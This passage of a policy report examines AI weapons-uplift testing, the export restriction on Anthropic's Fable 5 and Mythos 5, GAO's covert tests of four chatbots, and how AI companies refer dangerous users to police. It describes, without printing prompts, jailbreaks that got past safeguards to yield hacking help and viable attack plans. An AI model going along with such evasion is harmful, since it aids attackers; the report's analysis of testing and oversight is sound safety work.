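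OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is similar to CB-1. It covers models that could give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known threat, while the level above it, "Critical", covers models that could help experts create new ones. OpenAI first treated a product as High in this field in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It has treated GPT-5 and later models in that family the same way. A High rating is therefore a decision about safeguards and does not measure uplift.

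The companies run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Claude 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues also say earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Outsiders have trouble checking this work. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for how developers should report chemical and biological tests, which found that no company's report met all its criteria. The companies are also judging their own products, and a finding of danger means extra cost or delay. Companies have sometimes issued precautionary ratings despite this pressure, but those ratings are still weaker evidence than a trial by a tester with no product to sell.

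### What governments have published

Britain's AI Security Institute has published the more useful results. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus from its genetic sequence. This is close to the fourfold effect that Zhang and colleagues found, and both results concern written work.

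In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published results that included biology. The tests measured what the models could do, but not how much they helped people. CAISI is not known to have published a human trial of its own. It may have unpublished results, since officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing.

Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, but the 2025 laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. A piece written for METR suggests keeping the quick tests for every release and running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. If a trial showed that a released model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. The piece acknowledges that this would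 not work for open-weight models, because their release cannot be reversed.

He thinks AI companies could pay for the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million, or 38% of CAISI's budget.

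## Acting on the results: safeguards, release and later checks

Finding that a model gives dangerous help does little good until the developer fixes the problem. Since June 2026, no public rule has named an agency to pass on a chemical, biological or nuclear finding, so what happens next depends mostly on each company's agreements with the agencies that test its models.

### From finding to fix

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce what the testers saw, including the model version, the conversation, the number of attempts and the reason the answer matters. In biology, testers can usually share all of this, because little of it is classified, and the company can limit it to the employees who need it. Nuclear testers can show the full evidence only to employees with the right clearance, so the engineers who build the filters may get only a description of what to block, such as the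 NNSA's list of risk indicators.

Someone then has to judge how serious the finding is. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes the user further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use or is easier to find. Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, but the first criterion is close to uplift, so it would suit weapons testing too. The effort criterion would need more care, because a technique that only a skilled person can use scores low, and one skilled person might be enough for a biological attack.

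The developer can respond by training the model to refuse, adding a classifier, limiting who has access or delaying the release. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its assessments had found that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. The company knew that this restriction would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

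In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. This cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still caught harmful requests, but it did not report a government retest. An outside check is as useful after a company loosens a safeguard as after it repairs one, because either change can create a gap.

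The best-documented repair concerned hacking. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI is not known to have published its own account. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

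Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but a user can try more than once. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company might close the account long before then, and it says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. A retest should therefore measure how far a persistent user gets before the developer notices, as well as the share of requests the classifier blocks. It should also include variations on the original technique, because a classifier trained on one set of examples may miss similar ones.

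### If the developer disagrees

A developer may think a finding is wrong or too minor to justify a delay. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a company could apparently release the model over the government's objections once the 30-day voluntary review ended, though it might face legal and financial retaliation. Trump's June order disclaims any power to license models, so officials have to use other methods.

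| Method | What officials can do | Use by November 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ask for a fix, a delay or a smaller release | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | The company can refuse |
| Procurement pressure | End contracts and discourage contractors from using the model | The Pentagon acted against Anthropic, but over contract terms | The model stays on sale to the public |
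| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners can use the model | Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over hacking | Disputed legal basis, and no direct control over American users |
| Criminal law | Prosecute people who misuse a model | No known case against a developer for releasing one | Usually requires criminal intent or knowledge |

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic's newest models were under an export restriction at the time, which probably made the request harder to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the order's voluntary reviews to become more binding in practice, because a company that stays out while its competitors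 take part may face informal pressure.

Procurement pressure is a poor way to act on a test result. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, for example, was unrelated to any dangerous finding. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that a federal court ruled against the designation again in August, though a related case was still pending. Even a lawful designation would only have discouraged the Pentagon and its contractors from using the model.

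Criminal law mostly applies to users, but a developer could be prosecuted for willfully defying an export restriction. If a model revealed nuclear weapon designs, the government could ask a judge for an injunction, as it did against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. To get one, officials would at least have to show their evidence to a court.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a cyber risk. The decision involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear finding.

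Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They were built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply, Gizmodo reported. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

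The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who gave the government's version. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

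Anthropic replied that the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Amazon's report included one case in which Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later said it had tried the same task on eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and that all of them had succeeded. Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, but the company had a lot to lose and ran the comparison itself.

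Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs an export license. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

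The main legal doubt is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The user never receives the model's parameters, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not the same as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign companies copy models by collecting their answers. Rozenshtein thinks some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. He adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. The bill is fairly good evidence that Commerce was stretching the law.

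Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the department had also acted without an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. If Commerce acted on a weapons finding in the same way, it would bypass the agencies best able to judge whether the finding was right.

The Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The change also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, Tech Policy Press reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

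In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter described by Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company also promised more early access to its models and safeguards, staff to help government testers, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any system of approval.

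### Could the same power reach a weapons finding?

Commerce could probably use export controls to act on a chemical, biological or nuclear finding, and the legal basis would be stronger than it was in June. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter about any activity that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The regulations also limit what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programs, even when they export nothing, so Commerce could argue that it didn't need to prove a chatbot's answer was an export. Nobody is known to have tested this argument on an AI model.

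Export controls would still be a bad fit for much of the risk, because they restrict foreigners and the person planning a poisoning might be a US citizen. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company able to check its users' nationality could obey the same order and leave the model available to every American. The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already published widely, so they would be little use against an open-weight model after its release.

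A company would also find it harder to contest an order based on weapons risk. In June Anthropic could reproduce the reported flaws on other models and argue that they were trivial. If officials told a developer that its model had revealed something about nuclear weapons, most of its employees could not legally see the evidence. Except in an emergency, Commerce should show the finding to cleared staff at the company and have a second agency check it before restricting anything.

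Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write standards and procedures if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic also says that officials should be able to block an unsafe model through a transparent process set out in law. The company has an interest in fair procedures after losing its best products for more than two weeks, but that does not make the argument wrong. The existing tools either let a company ignore a serious finding or let one department withdraw a model over a weak one.

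### GAO's covert tests

Anthropic says that the American and British governments, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon's researchers still found a jailbreak within days. Even if it was as minor as Anthropic claims, the case is a good reason to keep testing models after release.

GAO secretly tested AI services in spring 2026, at Senator Hassan's request. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026 and was released on 18 November. Investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular AI services. They randomly assigned two services to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

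All four services produced information that could help with an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four also applied safeguards, such as refusing requests, deleting answers or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or identify which service gave which results.

GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that a bomb squad commander confirmed one of the devices would detonate. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that the two bomb plans contained no hallucinations, or invented facts. That claim seems too strong, because IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date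 did not match any scheduled event, and only the two services in the bomb scenario gave exact dates. The grid plans included inaccurate maps and overlooked walls that would have blocked the view.

The investigators did not compare the services with an ordinary internet search, so the tests did not measure uplift. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. MeriTalk reported that the investigators also assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that readers could not always tell what ChatGPT had contributed. That objection is fair, because a trained investigator can turn a mediocre answer into a decent plan.

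Each service was tested only once. If safeguards held half the time against people this persistent, all four services would still fail in one out of 16 sets of tests. The results are good evidence that such failures are not rare, but they cannot show how common the failures are or which service is safest.

GAO's tests also did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A bomb can count as a weapon of mass destruction in federal criminal law, but developers often have stronger filters for biology than for explosives, so the results may not carry over. Safeguards may not work much better for biology, though, since most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial had little trouble with them.

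### What the companies said

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Google noted that the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material, and said it designs its protections assuming that any one of them can fail. It also objected that the tests had no comparison group, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

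SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk and that GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. Those accounts may be less risky on average, but a domestic extremist can also pay for one, so moderating them less strictly is a weakness even if it helps explain GAO's results.

OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. It reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. By OpenAI's standards, only three of the original responses had broken its policies, and the new model refused all three requests. No outsider has verified these results. The rerun was also an easier test than the original, because OpenAI repeated the old requests instead of changing the next one after a refusal, as a real user would.

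If OpenAI's count is right, about 99% of the responses were acceptable, and GAO still got what it wanted. A model can therefore fail seriously even when almost all its responses are acceptable, because an attacker can collect the few useful answers and ignore the rest.

The companies also seem to have been slow to notice the investigators. One suspended an account only after testing had ended, IBTimes UK reported. Two others removed parts of the chat history, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

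Fixing the problem was harder because GAO kept its methods secret from the public and had apparently not given Anthropic enough detail to repeat the tests. In October the company was still asking for more, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Keeping the methods from the public was sensible, but GAO had less reason to withhold the conversations from the developers that had to make the repairs. Evidence can also be lost when testers delay reporting. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it study jailbreaks, so it may no longer have a conversation that a tester reports after six months.

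### Who should test the finished product

Testing a model before release, especially with its safeguards removed, can show what it is capable of while there is still time to delay the launch. Covert testing shows whether the finished service stops an ordinary customer and whether anyone at the company notices. A company could pass either test and fail the other. Its model might have no dangerous capabilities but be very poorly monitored, or it might have excellent filters around a model that would be very dangerous if stolen.

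CAISI has the technical skill for covert tests, but companies give it unreleased models voluntarily and might resent being tested in secret. CAISI and the companies could solve this by agreeing in advance that it may run tests without saying when or from which accounts. CAISI could still publish its results only if the White House let it. The FBI is good at undercover work, but companies and users might reasonably wonder whether its agents were checking a product or investigating a crime.

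The NNSA's scientists can't ask a public chatbot classified questions, but they could write unclassified ones for someone else to ask, then judge the answers on a secure computer.

Companies can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks, but only those that get the model to help with hacking. Such programs find problems quickly and cheaply, but the company decides which reports to take seriously and what to publish.

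GAO is probably the best choice to lead covert tests, because it works for Congress and neither the companies nor the White House controls its findings. It has also posed as a customer before, when it bought radioactive material with a forged license. But it lacks weapons scientists and is slow. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model that GAO tested.

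Congress could ask GAO to repeat the tests every six months with scientists borrowed from the national laboratories and the health agencies. The scientists could design harmless tasks that trigger the same safeguards as a weapons question, and include a group that uses only a search engine for comparison. GAO could give each company its transcripts within days, allow a fixed time for repairs, test again and then publish a summary that leaves out the methods.

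A few FBI officials would need to know about the tests in advance. If a company's monitoring worked as it should, the company might report GAO's investigators to the FBI, and agents could waste weeks investigating them as suspected terrorists.

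## Reporting dangerous users to the police

An AI company that finds a dangerous user can close the account, but the person may open one elsewhere or carry on with what they have already learned. Only the police can search a house or make an arrest. The company therefore has to decide whether to make a referral, which is a report to law enforcement about a user it believes may be dangerous.

In the United States, companies make most decisions about whether to report a user to the police themselves. Federal law lets them report a suspected attack in an emergency but rarely requires it. They also have to find a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of users, including many who write thrillers, study chemistry or are upset about the news.

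### Detection and human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the company's procedure. Automated systems look for warning signs in what people write and how they behave. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, including what came before it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the overall risk.

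The company needs people to check the alerts because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 10 million conversations and 10 are dangerous. If its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000 alerts will be false and no more than 10 will be real.

| | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.5 |
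| Harmless | 9,999,990 | About 10,000 |

About 10 alerts are true and 10,000 are false, so any one alert has roughly a 0.1% chance of being right. If the company forwarded them all, the FBI would have to look into about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

A classifier that caught every dangerous conversation would add only half a true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alerts, but a classifier that flags fewer harmless conversations usually misses more dangerous ones.

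The quality of the referrals therefore depends mostly on the reviewers:

**share of referrals that are right = (T × k) / (T × k + F × w)**

Here T is the number of true alerts, and k is the share of them that reviewers pass to the police. F is the number of false alerts, and w is the share of them that reviewers pass on. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers recognize 90% of the true alerts.

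| False alerts wrongly passed on | True referrals | False referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |

Reviewers have to dismiss about 999 of every 1,000 false alerts for even half the referrals to be right. They also have to work fast, because at five minutes an alert, 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours, or a full working day for about 104 people.

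A second round of review lets fewer false alerts through. If each round wrongly passed 3% of false alerts and the mistakes were independent, only 0.09% would get through both. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the second reviewer sees the conversations that misled the first.

How accurate a referral must be depends on what the police do with it. An 8% chance of a real plot could easily justify a discreet check of criminal records, but not sending an armed team to someone's home. The calculation also depends on the invented figure of one dangerous conversation in a million. If the figure were one in 10 million, more than half of the referrals from even the excellent reviewers in the last row would be wrong.

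Reviewers of weapons cases also need scientific help. OpenAI uses mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases. They may be good at recognizing a person close to violence, but a virologist would be better able to tell whether a question about a virus was routine.

### Closing the account

OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offense that merits a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and watch for new ones. Users can appeal.

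Banning a user is quick and doesn't involve the police, but the user learns that someone has noticed, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. Investigators might prefer the account to stay open for a few days, though the company would then be knowingly serving a suspected attacker. If the threat is serious, the company should call the police before it closes the account, or at least at the same time.

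### What federal law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what providers of communication and data-processing services may reveal about their users. Section 2702 of Title 18 generally prohibits a provider from disclosing the content of messages. However, a provider may give content to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception does not require the provider to disclose anything.

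Congress loosened this exception in 2002, when it removed the requirement that the danger be "immediate". A company can therefore report a threat that is weeks away if it honestly believes waiting would be dangerous. The exception still suits a bomb threat better than a biological plot, because someone who reads about pathogens for a year may not present an obvious emergency until it is nearly too late to act.

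Other exceptions are less reliable. A provider can disclose content with the user's consent, which companies try to obtain through their terms of service. It can also give police evidence of a crime if it found that evidence inadvertently, but a company that runs a classifier to look for dangerous conversations would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently. The law counts only American bodies as governmental entities, so a company that wants to warn a foreign police force may have to rely on consent or go through the FBI.

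It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it for email and rented computer storage. A company could argue that it is the recipient of what a user types to its model and can therefore consent to disclosure, as the Act allows recipients to do. Until the courts decide, a cautious company will assume that the Act applies.

By contrast, Section 2258A requires a provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The provider must then keep the material for a year, and the largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. The center reviews each report and sends it to the police, according to OpenAI's report on child safety. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

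OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. The company said it made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Over equal lengths of time, that is roughly 300 child-safety reports for every referral.

The legal duty explains only part of this gap. One user can be the subject of several child-safety reports, and software can recognize copies of known illegal images. A referral about violence requires someone to predict what a person will do, so weapons reporting could not simply copy the child-abuse system.

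Police can also approach the company. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. For the previous six months, it reported receiving 10 and disclosing data in response to one. The figures don't show why it disclosed data only once, and in some cases it may have had no matching account. Outside an emergency, American police generally need a warrant to make a provider hand over the content of conversations.

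California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a general duty to report. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Someone still planning such an attack has not yet caused harm, so a worrying conversation alone would probably not trigger the 24-hour rule.

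### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company reads its own users' conversations for its own reasons and reports what it finds, prosecutors can usually use the evidence. But if the company is acting for the government, a court could treat its search as a warrantless government search and exclude the evidence.

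To decide whether a private search counts as a government search, courts ask whether officials knew about and encouraged it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had their own purposes. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an appeals court ruled that an airline employee had acted for the government when he opened a suspicious case, because drug agents had paid him for earlier tips. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court found that drug tests by private railroads counted as government searches even where federal rules permitted but did not require them, because the government had strongly encouraged the testing.

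Ordinary safety monitoring looks like a private search rather than a government one, since a company has its own reasons for keeping attackers off its service. A general list of warning signs, such as the one the NNSA gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier, probably doesn't change that if the company decides how to use it, though a defense lawyer would still ask about it. If an FBI agent asked a company to search a named person's conversations without a warrant, there would be a much bigger risk of the search being treated as the government's.

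Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court ruled that police needed one to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but that no employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Until the Supreme Court decides the question, the safest referral contains only what a person at the company has read.

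### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-documented decision not to report a user to the police was OpenAI's, and it concerned guns rather than CBRN weapons. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported that she then killed five students and a teaching assistant at a school before killing herself.

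OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. They closed it but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that would have met the threshold for telling the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police.

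OpenAI defended its caution in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), saying that unannounced police visits can distress people and that reporting raises privacy concerns. Both points are fair, but Canadian police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet. Police could have combined a warning from OpenAI with what they already knew, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations. This is a good argument for sometimes referring cases that the company considers borderline, though nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

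After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI discovered this account after her name became public and gave it to the police as well.

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria for referrals, some of which the company had adopted in the preceding months. Under these criteria, a user may be considered dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds for automated alerts.

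With looser criteria, OpenAI will report more people like Van Rootselaar but also more harmless people. The figure of over 200 referrals dates from after the change, but OpenAI has not published how many were useful or how many concerned weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria are now too loose or still too strict.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible, and without the conversations the public can't judge whether the reviewers' mistake was reasonable or obvious.

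### Anthropic's biology cases

A user whose biology work raises concern may be a scientist with a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons but could also lead to medicines or vaccines.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was to host the work. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

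Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator returned within days.

| Case | Work | How much Claude helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering a mosquito-borne virus | The classifier blocked the original requests; Claude later helped edit research documents |
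| 2 | Adapting bird flu to mammals | Limited help from older, weaker models |
| 3 | Studying how a family of viruses evades immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | Designing molecules based on venoms | Went ahead largely unimpeded |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins | Went ahead largely unimpeded |

The last two projects did not trigger the classifier because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge new research by professionals. The fifth researcher also told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in progress reports, which looks suspicious, though scientists sometimes hide details from rivals.

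The first case is the only one in which Anthropic explicitly says it informed government authorities. It does not name the authorities or describe what it gave them. For the report as a whole, it says that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

It also does not explain the legal basis. Research that needs a grant and years of work is hard to call an emergency. Anthropic may therefore have relied on the users' agreement to its terms, or passed on conclusions instead of transcripts.

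The FBI can do little about a scientist in a foreign state laboratory who may have committed no crime. Information about such a person is probably more useful to agencies that study foreign weapons programs and to testers who need to simulate realistic adversaries. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

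The company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Yet in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "several potential plots", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If the researchers' names had been public, that phrase could have ended their careers.

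### Choosing an agency and keeping the evidence

Companies that make DNA to order from genetic sequences their customers send have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2010 and revised in 2023 advises them to check both the customer and the sequence. If an order raises concerns, the company should ask what it is for. If the answer doesn't resolve them, the company should refuse the order and contact the nearest FBI field office, where a WMD coordinator handles such calls.

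An AI company could copy two parts of this procedure. It could have a named contact for reports, so that a worried employee doesn't have to explain virology to a general tip line. It could also ask the customer for an explanation before calling the police, since a vaccine researcher could clear up a misunderstanding by showing where she works. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

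DNA companies have an easier job in other ways. They receive far fewer orders than a chatbot receives messages, they need a delivery address, and they can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens. But voluntary screening has had large gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of a deadly influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the fragments.

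No single agency suits every AI referral. The table suggests a sensible recipient for each situation and is not an official rule.

| Situation | Whom to tell first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that seems hours away in a known place | Local police, then the FBI | They can get there fastest |
| Suspected chemical, biological or nuclear plot in the United States | FBI field office | It has specialist agents and can investigate across state lines |
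| Dangerous user abroad | National police there, directly or through the FBI | American agents usually can't make an arrest |
| Suspicious research linked to a foreign state | FBI | It handles both crime and counterintelligence, and can alert other agencies |

The company also needs to preserve evidence that it would otherwise routinely delete. Investigators will want the user's messages and the model's replies, the times, the model version and the account details. They can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the demand once for another 90 days, but this can't recover records the provider has already deleted. In Anthropic's first case, the platform used a service that promised to retain no data, which hid the content of its users' conversations.

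Someone must then act on the referral. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida had guns and might attack a school. The bureau never passed the tip to its Miami office, and five weeks later the man killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. A company should therefore confirm that an investigator has received its report, and send the investigator anything new it learns.

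The agency should also report back, even if it can say only whether the referral was useful. Without that feedback, reviewers can't reliably learn which of their judgments were wrong, and the company can't estimate the terms k and w in the formula above.

### When the suspicion is wrong

Mistaken suspicion can do a lot of damage, as it did when the FBI wrongly investigated the scientist Steven Hatfill over the anthrax letters. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest", a label with no legal definition. Agents searched his home and followed him so closely that one of their cars ran over his foot, and he lost a university job. The Justice Department did not formally clear him until August 2008. The mistake also hurt the investigation, because Bruce Ivins, the scientist the FBI later blamed, was meanwhile helping it analyze anthrax samples.

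Steve Kurtz was an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died in her sleep of heart failure, and he called the emergency services. The responders noticed laboratory equipment and called the FBI, whose agents detained him and searched the house in protective suits. Tests soon showed that the bacteria posed no danger. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, which had cost $256, but never with a weapons crime. A judge threw out the case in 2008.

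The responders acted reasonably in reporting a home laboratory beside a dead body. The harm came from what officials did after the innocent explanation was clear. When reporting a user, an AI company can reduce the risk of similar harm by describing exactly what it saw, including any evidence of a harmless purpose, and by leaving out labels such as "terrorist".

Reporting can also discourage people from seeking help. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it reviewed conversations and might go to the police. Al-Sibai described an angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might not mention them to a chatbot that could have pointed them to a doctor.

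### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

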